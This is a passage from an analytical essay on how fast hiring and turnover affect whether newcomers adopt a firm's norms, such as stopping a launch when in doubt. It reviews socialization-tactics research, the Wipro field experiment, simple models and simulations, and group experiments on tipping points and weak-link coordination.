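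They called these ways of introducing people "tactics," although a firm may never have chosen them. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, points out that the tactics may just reflect the norms of an organization's dominant members. A firm that is too busy to train anyone is also using a tactic in this sense. The first weeks matter in the theory because starting a job makes people anxious. They don't yet know what their colleagues expect, so they look for cues and are easier to influence than they will be later.

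### Three ways to respond

Suppose an engineer takes over reviewing products before launch from someone who held up any launch he had doubts about. If she reviews products as he did, her response is custodial. If she replaces his checklist with automated tests but still holds up doubtful launches, she has changed the methods but kept the purpose, which is content innovation in the theory's terms. If she decides that a reviewer's real job is to help teams launch on time, she has changed the purpose of the role, which is role innovation.

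Role innovation is the most obvious threat to the norm here, but content innovation can weaken it too, because an automated test leaves less room for a half-formed doubt. A custodial newcomer keeps whatever practices are already in place, so if the predecessor had approved every product without scrutiny, the newcomer would do the same.

Most firms presumably want newcomers to conform in some ways and bring new ideas in others. In earlier work that Epstein describes, Schein distinguished people who accept all of an organization's norms, people who reject them all, and people who accept only the "pivotal" ones that the organization can't do without. A firm that wants to stay cautious about launches but hear new ideas about everything else needs people who accept only the pivotal norms. The tactics are a blunt way to get them, because each one raises or lowers newcomers' conformity in general.

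### The six pairs of tactics

The table gives an example of each tactic and shows which of the two the theory expects to produce more custodial responses.

| Pair | Example of the first | Example of the second | More custodial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Thirty recruits take the same course together | Each recruit learns alone, like an apprentice | Collective |
| Formal or informal | Recruits train for a month away from working staff | A recruit starts real work on the first day and picks up the job | Formal |
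| Sequential or random | A trainee auditor completes known stages in a set order | A trainee does whatever work comes in that week | Sequential |
| Fixed or variable | Probation ends after six months | Probation ends when the manager thinks the recruit is ready | Variable |
| Serial or disjunctive | A nurse learns from the nurse whose post she is taking | The first person in a new post works it out for herself | Serial |
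| Investiture or divestiture | A firm tells an experienced designer to work in her own way | A firm starts every recruit on junior tasks and criticizes old habits | Divestiture |

Epstein explains most of these predictions by how anxious each tactic makes newcomers. She proposes that newcomers with nothing to worry about follow the path set for them, very anxious ones stick to the rules, and moderately anxious ones experiment. When the stages are known, newcomers have little to worry about, and they conform because that is how they advance. When probation is open-ended, the manager who decides when it ends has a lot of power, and worried recruits try to please him. Divestiture unsettles newcomers' sense of who they are, whereas investiture leaves them confident enough to try their own ideas.

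This explanation is hard to test. Both very low and very high anxiety lead to conformity, so a researcher who doesn't measure anxiety can explain almost any result afterwards.

Epstein is more careful about individual and informal teaching, where she expects the response to depend on the teacher. A lone recruit who works beside a cautious engineer will probably become cautious too.

### Training in batches

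When newcomers outnumber veterans, a course is much more attractive than individual teaching, because one instructor can teach twenty people at once.

*Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) describes how Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, trained its call-center agents. Agents usually joined in batches of 15 to 25 and went through every stage of training together. They had a day of orientation, two weeks of voice training and about six weeks on the customer's products and procedures. They began taking calls only after these roughly two months together, and had supervision and more classes for another six weeks.

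The theory expects batch training to produce custodial responses, in which newcomers accept the role as it is, because everyone gets the same message and departing from the group is hard. But people who are "in the same boat" also work out together what the job is really about, and Epstein notes that the resulting solidarity may make them more resistant to the organization.

An instructor might tell twenty new engineers that anyone may stop a launch. At lunch, one of them says that her last employer said the same, and that the first person to try it was never promoted again. A few others tell similar stories, and by the end of the meal the group has decided that the rule is for show. A recruit who heard the talk alone would have returned to a desk among veterans and might have asked one of them whether people really do stop launches. Members of the group are less likely to ask because they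 think they already know the answer.

Batch training makes a cohort more uniform without ensuring that it agrees with the rest of the firm. That agreement depends heavily on whether veterans are present when the recruits discuss what they have heard. Having the instructor there may not be enough, especially if she is a professional trainer who has never worked on a launch.

### When nobody has held the role before

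Serial teaching bears most directly on whether a norm survives. The veteran shows the newcomer how to do the job and, through his reactions, what colleagues expect. Epstein describes this as grooming a successor. She adds that it may cause the organization to stagnate and may lead its members to treat anyone unlike the existing role models as deviant.

Serial socialization also requires someone who has done the job. A fast-growing firm creates many posts that no one has held, such as the first manager of an office in another country, as well as teams with no veterans. People in these posts and teams get disjunctive socialization whether or not the firm wants them to innovate. They may be confused for a while, but no predecessor limits what they do, so the theory predicts that they will change the role.

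New teams often consist of people who trained together (collective socialization) and have no experienced teammates to learn from (disjunctive socialization). Socialization theory predicts that the first leads to conformity and the second to innovation. Both could happen at once if the recruits conform to each other and so develop a shared way of working that differs from the rest of the firm's.

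A newcomer's supervisor may have little experience of supervising. Epstein studied the main engineering group of a computer company that had grown by more than 20% a year for six years, a rate far below doubling each year. She considered supervisors the most important people in a newcomer's introduction to the firm. She restricted her study to people who had been supervisors for at least a year, to exclude those still learning the job. Only about a third of the group's roughly 200 supervisors qualified. Many of the others had probably been engineers there for some time, so they may have known very well how engineers behaved, but most would have had little practice at responding when a member of their own team raised a doubt.

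Remote work presumably makes serial teaching even harder. A recruit at home can attend the same course as everyone else, but she won't overhear how the next team handles a bad test result. An AI assistant with access to the firm's documents could answer many of her questions and save veterans' time. But it would be more reliable on written rules than on how colleagues react when someone invokes them, and she would ask her colleagues fewer questions.

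### Early tests and Jones's revision

Epstein tested the theory at the same computer company by interviewing 13 supervisors. She used seven pairs of tactics. The extra one contrasted firms where a single early failure ends a person's chances of promotion with firms where everyone keeps getting new chances. The company was known for innovation, so she expected its supervisors to describe the tactics that the theory links to innovation, and they did on six of the seven pairs. All 12 who discussed the general climate described it as unstructured, and ten of the 12 who discussed how people learned about career options said newcomers did so "by osmosis" or by asking.

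The exception was the company's lack of fixed career timetables. According to the theory, people conform when they don't know how long each stage of a career will last, but this company was innovative anyway. Epstein suggests that uncertainty about promotion need not make people anxious in a fast-growing firm.

Her study only weakly supports the theory because she didn't measure how any newcomer responded, but inferred it from the company's reputation. The company also looked for creative and individualistic recruits, who might have innovated under almost any tactics.

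Most later research has used a questionnaire that Gareth Jones introduced in 1986. As Batistič explains in *Looking beyond* (2018), Jones arranged the six pairs of tactics on a single scale. The collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investiture tactics are at one end, which he called institutionalized socialization. He expected these to make newcomers accept their roles passively. Their opposites make up individualized socialization, which he expected to encourage people to question how things are done.

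Jones reversed the original theory on two of the pairs. Van Maanen and Schein expected fixed timetables and investiture to encourage innovation, but Jones put both at the conforming end. He reasoned that structure reduces uncertainty, and that someone who knows the timetable and feels welcome has little reason to question the role. Van Maanen and Schein thought the same security would free people to experiment. Epstein's result on timetables fits Jones better, though it comes from one company.

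Cable and colleagues also object that the individualized end of Jones's scale describes an employer that provides no training, information or mentor, whereas Van Maanen and Schein had allowed for firms that deliberately build on each recruit's strengths. Comparing the two ends therefore partly compares employers that make an effort with employers that don't, and it would be unsurprising if newcomers were happier where the employer made an effort.

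### Surveys of newcomers

Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those who reported more institutionalized socialization had attempted and made fewer changes to their roles. They were also clearer about what the job involved, less stressed, more satisfied and committed, and less inclined to quit. But graduates with more individualized socialization rated their own performance higher.

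The result on role changes is the most relevant to norms, and it supports the broad idea that structure produces custodial responses. It can't show which tactics were responsible, because the analysis combined all six. It also doesn't show that the tactics caused the response. An employer that wants people to follow procedure will probably train them in a structured way, hire people who like procedure, and give them jobs with little room for change, and any of these could produce the response. The graduates were all still newcomers after ten months, so the study can't show what they did as veterans.

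Two meta-analyses in 2007 combined many such studies. Alan Saks and colleagues covered 30 articles, and Talya Bauer and colleagues used 70 samples of newcomers in *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*. According to Batistič's summary, institutionalized socialization was associated with less confusion about the role, less intention to quit, and more confidence, satisfaction, commitment and acceptance by colleagues. It was also associated with a more custodial attitude to the role and, unlike in Ashforth and Saks's survey, with better job performance.

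The meta-analyses also found that the serial and investiture tactics, which Jones called social, had the strongest relationship with how newcomers fared, while the collective and formal tactics had the weakest. If the relationship is causal, this is bad news for a fast-growing firm, because a course for recruits is much easier to expand than the supply of veterans.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The social tactics include both having a role model and feeling accepted, so the result could come mostly from feeling accepted. A recruit who is enjoying the job may also remember her colleagues as more helpful than they were. This would inflate the relationship more for the social tactics than for the others, because enjoying the job is less likely to change her memory of facts such as whether she took a course with other recruits.

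Newcomers also affect how much they learn. Ashforth, Sluss and Saks (2007), in *Socialization tactics, proactive behavior, and newcomer learning*, followed 150 business and engineering graduates through their first seven months at work. Institutionalized socialization and the graduates' own initiative were each associated with learning. A determined recruit who asks questions can learn some of what a firm fails to teach, if someone nearby knows the answers.

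### The Wipro experiment

Cable and colleagues studied induction at Wipro with a field experiment, which gives better evidence about cause and effect than a survey. They changed part of the first day for some batches of newcomers who joined between November 2010 and January 2011, then recorded who had left by the end of May 2011.

All 605 agents got Wipro's usual introduction, which focused on skills, and 408 of them got nothing more. Another 101 had an extra hour about the company, in which a senior leader and a star performer talked about its values and achievements and the agents wrote down what made them proud to join. The remaining 96 had an extra hour about themselves. They wrote about what made them distinctive and when they had been at their best, then introduced themselves to their future work group in those terms. Agents in these two smaller groups also received sweatshirts and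 a badge, with the company's name for the first group and the agent's own name for the second.

Turnover was 47% higher among agents who had the usual introduction, and 27% higher among those who had the hour about the company, than among those who had the hour about themselves. Since 55% of all the agents left, these figures imply that about 59% left after the usual introduction, 51% after the hour about the company and 40% after the hour about themselves. Agents who had the hour about themselves were still less likely to leave after the researchers allowed for age, sex, experience, location and customer served. Turnover did not differ significantly between the hour about the company and the usual introduction.

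Customer satisfaction scores were available for only 97 agents, all serving the same customer. Agents who had the usual introduction scored about ten percentage points lower than those who had the hour about themselves.

These are large effects for one hour, and the study's design gives some reason to doubt their size. The researchers assigned whole batches of 15 to 25 people to each version of the first day, so each of the smaller groups probably contained only four to seven batches. An unusually good trainer or one very unhappy agent could have affected a whole batch. The groups were also spread unevenly across four customers, and all 43 agents for one customer had received the hour about the company. The researchers adjusted for this, but such adjustments are less reliable with so few customers.

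The same article reports a laboratory experiment in which 175 students did data entry after similar introductions, with similar results. That experiment deserves less weight than the Wipro study. Other researchers have alleged that some of Gino's other papers contain falsified data, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work, Cable writes that Gino led the laboratory study and that he and Staats don't have its data. Staats led the work at Wipro, and Cable writes that he and Staats still have those data and have reproduced the results.

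The experiment tests investiture. It provides little evidence about serial teaching or about training in batches, since everyone at Wipro trained that way. Keeping more recruits helps a firm pass on its norms, because recruits must stay to become veterans. But an agent who stays because he can be himself at work may also keep habits from his last job. The hour about the company, in which a leader and an admired colleague described what the firm valued, came closer to an attempt to teach norms, but the researchers didn't measure whether agents took up those values.

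### Adjustment and norms

Most of this research also doesn't measure whether newcomers follow particular norms. In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found 256 suitable studies and combined the results of 183. The main signs of successful adjustment in their model are instead that newcomers understand their role, can do the work, feel accepted and think they fit in. The later outcomes are satisfaction, commitment, intention to quit, well-being, and performance as rated by someone else.

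A recruit could do well on all of these measures while the firm's norm disappeared. Suppose the engineers who decided over lunch that nobody really stops a launch now work together on a new team. A researcher asks one of them whether she knows what her colleagues expect of her, whether they accept her and whether she fits in. She can truthfully say yes to all three, because she has adjusted very well to her own cohort's norm.

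Better data on adjustment wouldn't solve this problem. *Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience* (2020) followed 985 new hires at a Fortune 500 technology company over their first year, using data from the newcomers, managers and company records. That reduces the risk that the results merely reflect cheerful people answering every question positively. But the study still tracked how well newcomers understood the role, mastered its tasks and felt accepted. A manager's rating wouldn't reveal the problem either if the manager had joined with the same cohort.

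Bauer and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Lisa van der Werff and Finian Buckley, who found that newcomers became more willing to rely on colleagues and to speak honestly about their feelings. This willingness grew in bursts followed by plateaus. If raising a doubt about a launch takes the same kind of trust, researchers who survey newcomers during an early plateau could mistake someone who doesn't yet feel safe for someone who has rejected the norm.

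## Models of a norm under constant hiring and departure

A survey can follow newcomers for a year or so, but a firm's norms may take much longer to change, and by then many of the respondents will have left. Some researchers therefore use mathematical models to simulate hiring, teaching and departures over any length of time.

### An illustrative equation

As an illustration, let x be average adherence to a norm, such as the norm that a doubt justifies delaying a launch. A value of 0 means nobody follows the norm, and 1 means everybody always does. Recruits arrive with an average adherence of h. Managers pull everyone towards full adherence at a continuous yearly rate s. If s is 1, a person's gap from full adherence shrinks by 63% in a year.

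The firm hires at a yearly rate of g + q, because it has to replace the people who leave as well as grow. Hiring moves the average towards h. Departures don't move it at all if the people who leave are typical of the staff. Together, hiring and management give:

dx/dt = (g + q)(h − x) + s(1 − x)

The average stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at:

x = ((g + q)h + s)/(g + q + s)

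This is an average of what recruits bring (h), weighted by the hiring rate, and what managers want (1), weighted by the strength of the managers' pull. The table shows where the average settles if 10% of the staff leave each year.

| Yearly growth | h = 0.3, s = 1 | h = 0.3, s = 0.5 | h = 0.6, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 100% (doubling) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
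| 300% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

With h at 0.3 and s at 1, the average settles near 0.84 in a firm that grows by 20% a year and near 0.69 in one that doubles every year. Recruits learn at the same rate in both firms, typically going from 0.3 on arrival to 0.74 after a year and 0.91 after two. The doubling firm has a lower average only because a larger share of its staff are recent hires.

To reach 0.84, the doubling firm would need its managers to pull 2.8 times as hard or its recruits to arrive at 0.65 instead of 0.3. Either change sounds difficult, but a firm can combine smaller versions of both.

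The equation also implies that the average moves quickly. If a firm at 0.84 starts doubling every year, it gets halfway to 0.69 in less than five months. If it later returns to 20% growth, it recovers half the decline in six to seven months, so in this model fast growth does no lasting damage.

That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that s stays the same however many people need teaching. The doubling firm has 1.2 newcomers per veteran, compared with 0.3 at the firm that grows by 20%. If s fell in inverse proportion to that ratio, it would drop from 1 to 0.27, and the doubling firm would settle at 0.48. This is an extreme case, since a manager can address a hundred people as easily as ten. But the result depends at least as much on how growth affects teaching as on the number of newcomers.

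### When colleagues do the teaching

Now suppose that managers do nothing about the norm, and colleagues influence each other equally. When a veteran at 0.9 works with a recruit at 0.3, they move to 0.8 and 0.4, and their average stays at 0.6. Equal influence makes people more alike without changing the average, so only hiring changes it, always towards h.

The gap between the average and h then halves in ln 2/(g + q) years, which is also the median tenure. The two match because, after that time, half of the staff have arrived since the start. They brought an average of h, and the other half brought the old average. The two groups may have mixed their norms thoroughly by talking to each other, but that mixing does not change the overall average. At a firm that doubles every year, half of the original gap is gone in ten months.

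The result is very different if only newcomers adjust. Suppose recruits change during their first year, fast enough to close 90% of a fixed gap, and then never change again. The table shows how long the difference between the firm's average and h takes to halve once the pattern has settled.

| Who adjusts, and to whom | 20% growth | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adjusts to everyone | 2.4 years | 10 months |
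| Newcomers adjust to all their colleagues | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Newcomers adjust to veterans only | 26 years | 11 years |

Unless newcomers copy veterans perfectly, the norm still eventually drifts to h, because each cohort copies the previous one slightly imperfectly and then becomes the model for the next. But at the doubling firm, the drift is more than four times slower if newcomers copy veterans than if they copy whoever is around, including each other. At the firm that grows by 20%, it is only about twice as slow, because most colleagues there are veterans anyway. Putting a veteran on every team therefore helps more in a fast-growing firm, although such a firm has fewer veterans to spare.

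### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

Harrison and Carroll published a much fuller model in 1991 and developed it in their 2006 book. Each employee in the model has a score, called enculturation, for how well they fit the culture managers want. The main variables are how many people enter and leave, how fast the firm grows, how selectively it hires, how strongly managers and coworkers socialize people, and how fast that socialization decays.

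In each period, the simulation adds new hires, updates everyone's score and removes the people who leave. Brahm and Poblete (2024), in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*, describe the scores as pulled toward both the culture that management advocates and the average belief of other members. The 1991 paper used the model to compare how long different types of organization take to reach a stable culture and how much their members then agree. These types included Japanese firms with long-term employment, government bureaucracies and American corporations that keep their employees at arm's length.

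The illustrative equation can include decay too. Let d be the yearly rate at which people lapse from the norm when nobody reinforces it, and w the strength of coworkers' influence. Then a person whose own adherence is y changes at this rate:

dy/dt = s(1 − y) + w(x − y) − dy

This is a simplification, not Harrison and Carroll's own formula. The coworker term cancels out across the firm, for the same reason as before. If coworkers have no influence, someone who stays long enough approaches s/(s + d), and the firm's average settles between that level and h. The faster the firm hires, the closer the average is to h.

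Fast growth can therefore strengthen a norm. Suppose managers rarely mention launch safety (s = 0.1) and people get careless over time (d = 0.4), so long-serving staff head towards 0.2. The firm recruits careful people (h = 0.6). If 10% of staff leave each year, the firm settles at 0.35 when it grows by 20% a year and at 0.45 when it doubles each year. Faster growth helps here because recruits are more careful than the existing staff. Whether growth weakens or strengthens a norm depends on whether people follow it better or worse after time at the firm than they did on arrival.

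### Who leaves

The equation so far assumes that the people who leave are typical. Harrison and Carroll drop that assumption and make people who don't fit more likely to leave, an effect they call alienation. In an article on mergers from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006), Carroll names alienation as one of the three strongest influences in the model, along with selective hiring and socialization by managers. Coworkers can drive someone out by ignoring them, and managers can do it by giving them unpleasant assignments.

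The table adds this effect to the illustration. It shows where average adherence settles at the doubling firm (h = 0.3, s = 1), depending on how many people leave each year and who they are.

| Who leaves | 10% exits | 30% exits |
|---|---|---|
| People who never follow the norm | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| People no more attached to it than new recruits | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A typical mix of staff | 0.69 | 0.64 |
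| People who always follow it | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Higher turnover strengthens the norm if the people who leave follow it less than the recruits who replace them, and has no effect if both groups follow it equally. If the firm is losing the people who follow the norm most closely, tripling the exit rate lowers adherence by about a tenth of the full scale.

Growth dilutes a norm that recruits follow less than existing staff do, regardless of who leaves, because each new post adds a recruit without removing anyone.

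In simulated mergers between firms with different cultures, the cultures blend more slowly if the merged firm is growing and faster if it is shrinking. They also blend faster when the acquirer is much larger than the firm it buys. Growth may slow blending because the merged firm also has to absorb newcomers from neither original firm. However, merged firms that grow or shrink take longer to recover their culture than those that stay the same size, so fast blending doesn't imply a fast return to the old norm.

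The 2006 book is also known for the finding that culture changes little. According to a review in *Business Digest*, Harrison and Carroll emphasize that an organization's culture is "quite surprisingly, very static." The illustration shows how this can happen even in a model where everyone eventually leaves. After five years of doubling, almost all of the staff are different people, yet the average is still 0.69 because recruits keep arriving and learning at the same rates. Turnover alone won't move the average, but a change in who the firm hires or how it teaches them will.

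### Uneven tenure as a sign of uneven culture

Research on gaps between cohorts has mostly used differences in tenure as a stand-in for differences in views about how to behave. If people learn a firm's culture gradually, a team with a wide spread of tenures should also have a wide spread of views. Carroll and Harrison tested this reasoning on simulated top management teams in 1998. The link between the two spreads was usually positive, as other researchers had assumed, but its strength varied with the circumstances.

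Teams A and B from the earlier comparison of tenure measures have equally spread tenures, but Team A's run from one year to five and Team B's from eight to twelve. With h at 0.3 and s at 1, adherence runs from 0.74 to almost 1 in Team A, whereas everyone in Team B is above 0.999. After eight years there is almost nothing left to learn, so a four-year gap in tenure makes almost no difference to adherence.

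This casts doubt on the usual explanation of why teams with uneven tenure lose people. If cultural differences made people leave, uneven tenure should increase departures most in new teams, where it accompanies real differences in outlook. Sørensen found the reverse among television managers, so either something other than culture caused those departures, or the managers don't learn in the steady way the models assume.

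The simulations revealed a second problem. A departure disrupts a team as well as changing its mix of tenures. If a recruit replaces a veteran and another colleague then leaves, the cause may be the disruption or the new gap in tenure, and a single measure of uneven tenure can't separate the two. Carroll and Harrison proposed replacing it with three measures, each tied to a different social process.

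### Influence networks

A model in which everyone influences everyone equally leaves out friendship, rank and where people sit. Carroll and Harrison simulated influence networks in which the strength of people's ties when they joined either depended on their cohort or was random. They then varied the size of the organization, how selective it was and how many people left.

Under these conditions, the network settled into a stable pattern and kept it as individuals came and went. At higher turnover, cohort-based influence made the network stronger and more equal. Carroll and Harrison concluded that this kind of influence promotes cultural stability.

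This runs against the worry that a cohort will act as a bloc and break away from the older staff. Perhaps cohort ties help because they spread influence among more people, so the culture depends less on a few well-connected people who might leave. However, a stable culture may still differ from the one the founders had. The experiments varied turnover and size but not growth, so they don't show what happens when one cohort is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

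Emery (2014), in *Opinion transmission in organizations*, reports a similar simulation in which people seek advice from colleagues. Members could maintain a shared opinion despite constant turnover, depending on how people chose their advisers, how open newcomers were to influence, and how fast people joined and left. The turnover rate mattered partly because it created an informal hierarchy based on length of stay.

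That fits the earlier illustration, where copying veterans and copying everyone led to different results. Recruits who seek out the longest-serving colleague they can find will preserve far more of a norm than recruits who ask whoever sits nearest. But in a firm with a median tenure of ten months, even that colleague may not have been there long.

### When turnover helps an organization learn

An established way of working may be wrong or outdated, though the discussion so far has assumed the norm is worth keeping. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) presents a model in which some turnover helps an organization detect such problems.

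In March's model, reality consists of 30 questions, each with a right answer of 1 or −1 that nobody observes directly. At a firm that launches products, one question might be whether a certain odd test result signals a real fault. Each of the 50 employees starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no view) on every question. The organization also has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts at 0 on every question.

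Employees and the code then learn from each other. In each period, an employee who disagrees with the code on a question adopts its answer with probability p₁, the speed of socialization. The code learns from the employees whose answers are right on more questions than its own. If most of that group disagree with the code on a question, the code's answer stays the same with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ is how readily the code learns and k is the number in the group who disagree minus the number who don't. If five disagree, two agree and p₂ is 0.5, then k is 3 and the code's answer changes with a probability of 87.5%.

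In March's model, everyone ends up believing the same things, some of them false. March ran each version 80 times and found that organizations ended with more knowledge when they socialized people slowly. Fast learners benefit individually by quickly picking up what the organization's code already contains. But the code can gain knowledge only from people who disagree with it, and after a few rounds of fast socialization nobody does. At the same average learning speed, a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group. Slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, though fast learners got most of the benefit.

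Turnover is another source of disagreement. March gave each employee a fixed chance per period of leaving and being replaced by someone with random beliefs. This always lowered the average employee's knowledge. When socialization was slow, more turnover also made the code worse, because people left before they had learned much. When socialization was fast, a moderate amount of turnover improved the code, because the recruits, who knew less than the people they replaced, were occasionally right about something everyone else had wrong.

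The case for turnover is stronger when the world changes. March gave each right answer a 2% chance of flipping per period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than guessing, because by then everyone agreed and no one could notice that the answers had changed. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely.

Later work has mostly supported a modest version of this result. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a simulation with more realistic features, low levels of turnover were beneficial and reduced the harm from fast socialization. But turnover may not be the best way to get new ideas. In exploratory simulations for *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, Walker (2018) found that letting existing employees experiment a little at random worked better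 than turnover. Brahm and Poblete also question whether a uniform culture has to be rigid. In their model, everyone shares the same beliefs, and if those beliefs are accurate, people are better at judging when to stop following tradition.

In March's model, the benefit came from moderate turnover combined with fast socialization. If a firm doubles every year and its veterans are too busy to teach, it has many newcomers and slow socialization, the combination that did worst. The comparison is rough, since March's organization always has 50 members and a period in the model has no fixed length in months.

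Recruits also have to differ from the firm and from each other. March points out that choosing recruits whose beliefs resemble the code would greatly reduce the benefit. This creates a conflict for an employer, because hiring people who already share its norms is one of the most effective ways to protect those norms. A firm could try to select for agreement on a few norms, such as stopping a launch when in doubt, and for variety in everything else.

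The norm of raising doubts may matter more than the others because it lets a firm learn from its newcomers. The model assumes that the code can learn from people who disagree with it, but at a real firm someone has to speak up first. If a recruit recognizes a fault she saw at her last employer and keeps quiet because her new colleagues seem to want her to, the firm gains nothing from her different background. Newcomers are also the people least likely to know about the norm.

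### What the models assume

Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Agent-based models and hypothesis testing*, list March's paper and Harrison and Carroll's book among the simulations whose effects were never checked against real organizations. They also warn that such models have so many adjustable parts that a modeler can make one fit almost any data. They tested their own model against an international sample of about 400 firms, but that model concerned how a firm's structure affects innovation, not how hiring affects its norms.

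Other studies provide evidence on some of the assumptions individually. Jackson and colleagues followed bank executives, and their results partly support the assumption that misfits leave. But the study measured differences in background, and a person with an unusual degree may still follow all of the firm's norms.

The assumption that colleagues influence each other equally is almost certainly wrong, given what Zenger and Lawrence found about which engineers talk to each other. Carroll and Harrison's network model is closer to their findings. In March's model, people learn only from the organizational code, so Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006) had to add direct learning between colleagues in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*. They also added knowledge that nobody can write down. Much of what people know about a norm is of this kind,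 such as how a particular director looks when someone proposes a delay.

The assumption that newcomers change more than veterans is plausible, and it strongly affects the results. But Ashforth and Saks's survey of graduates stopped after ten months and didn't measure what older colleagues learned from the graduates. So it can't show whether a real firm is closer to the top row of the table on who adjusts, where half the difference disappears in ten months, or the bottom row, where that takes 11 years.

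In the illustrative equation, influence is also proportional to the number of recruits. Ten recruits who ignore the norm lower the average ten times as much as one does, however many others already ignore it. Experiments on critical mass suggest that a minority can instead have little effect until it reaches a certain size, and then change the whole group's norm.

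## When newcomers change the norm instead of adopting it

Experiments suggest that a newcomer majority, which a firm has after more than doubling in a year, is neither necessary nor sufficient to change a norm. Determined minorities have overturned a group's convention, and some groups have kept a demanding standard after growing to six times their original size.

### How a quarter of a group can be enough

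For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

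In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other members switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The threshold is sharp because, in the researchers' model, each person remembers roughly the last 12 encounters and picks the name that seems most likely to match. For example, if everyone except the confederates still uses the old name, the chance that more than half of someone's last 12 partners used the new one is about 1 in 1,500 when confederates are 15% of the group and about 1 in 70 when they are 25%. At 25%, a few people switch by chance, and each switch makes the next more likely. With a smaller minority, the rare convert goes back to the old name before anyone follows.

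The model's threshold is lower when people remember fewer encounters. This may matter a lot at a fast-growing firm, where many people have seen only a few launches.

Centola and colleagues warn that the critical mass is not always 25%. Earlier simulations had put it as low as 10%, and studies of gender conventions in organizations had suggested 30% or even 40%. A name for a face is also easy to give up, because neither name is better and nobody feels that people *ought* to use the old one. When the researchers gave the people in their model a bias towards the established name, a slightly larger minority could still overturn it, but they got that result from the model rather than from real people who cared about the outcome.

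Most people in a new job try to fit in, but the confederates also agreed perfectly and never gave in. At the firm that doubles every year, newcomers are 55% of the staff, so nearly half of them would have to behave like the confederates to make up a quarter of the firm.

### Norms that outlast their founders

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment in which they replaced the members of small groups one at a time. The members estimated how far a point of light moved in a dark room. The light was still, but people in the dark see such a light drift, and other people's estimates affect how far they think it moved. The groups began with mostly confederates, who gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the confederates with new participants, and later replaced those participants too.

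The exaggeration survived several replacements after the last confederate had left, so people were passing on a norm from founders they had never met. But it gradually shrank until the estimates were back to normal, even though no wave of newcomers had overwhelmed the groups. Each new participant presumably based his estimate partly on the others' and partly on what he saw, and what he saw always pulled his estimate toward normal. The illustrative equation produces the same slow drift when newcomers copy veterans imperfectly.

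Ten years later, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan taught groups one of two strategies for a shared task. Both strategies worked, but one was needlessly complicated. Successive members kept the simple strategy over several generations and soon dropped the complicated one.

To a recruit, stopping a launch over a half-formed doubt may look like the complicated strategy. The delays are obvious and most doubts turn out to be unfounded, while nobody sees the accidents that stopping prevents. Someone who had lived through an accident would need no persuading, but at a firm where only 9% of the staff have been there for three years, most people can judge the norm only by its delays. A norm like this probably needs more teaching than one whose benefits people notice for themselves.

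In these experiments, newcomers arrived one by one. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) studied groups that sometimes received many at once. It analyzed about 1.5 million decisions by some 135,000 players of Ikariam, an online game in which up to 17 players share an island. Players can give wood to a shared sawmill, which raises everyone's production, or spend it on their own towns. They join more islands as they advance, so the same person can be established on one island and new on another. Established players can't refuse or expel anyone.

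Players gave 32% of their available resources on islands where they were established, but only 14% during their first two weeks on a new one. Their giving then rose steadily and levelled off at about 40% after 20 weeks. Giving averaged about 50% on islands with no newcomers in a two-week period and about 10% on islands with ten or more, which was a majority of even the largest group.

The established players had hardly changed, even though the fall in the island's average looks like a norm collapsing. Each additional newcomer lowered that average by 2.7 percentage points but lowered the average among established players by only 0.3. Most of the fall came from the larger share of people who hadn't yet started to give much.

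The study can't show that newcomers were learning a norm rather than following their own interests. Players with small towns have less to gain from a better sawmill, and about half of the gap between newcomers and established players disappeared once Otten and colleagues controlled for town size. But the longer players stayed, the more closely their giving resembled that of others on their island, which self-interest alone doesn't easily explain. The resemblance was weak even for established players, with a correlation of 0.21.

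### Growing a group without losing its standard

On an island, one mean player harms the others only slightly, but in some kinds of work one careless person can undo what everyone else has done. Economists study this with a "weak-link" game, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns a payoff that depends on that number and the lowest number anyone picked. In Weber's version, from *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, everyone earns 90 cents a round if all pick 7. But a player who picks 7 loses 30 cents if someone else picks 1, while picking 1 always earns 30 cents.

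Everyone would like the whole group to pick 7, but picking 7 is worthwhile only if you trust every other player to do the same. In earlier experiments, 86% of pairs had settled on 7 by the fifth round, while groups of 14 to 16 always fell to 1.

Weber tested whether a large group could keep a high standard if it started small. Two people played several rounds, and others then joined, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. In some sessions, the people waiting to join watched from the same room and knew the lowest number picked in every earlier round, and the players knew they had this information. In others, they waited elsewhere and joined without it. The table shows the lowest number picked in each session during the group's fourth round with 12 players.

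| How the group reached 12 players | Lowest number in each session |
|---|---|
| Began with 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew from two, and entrants knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
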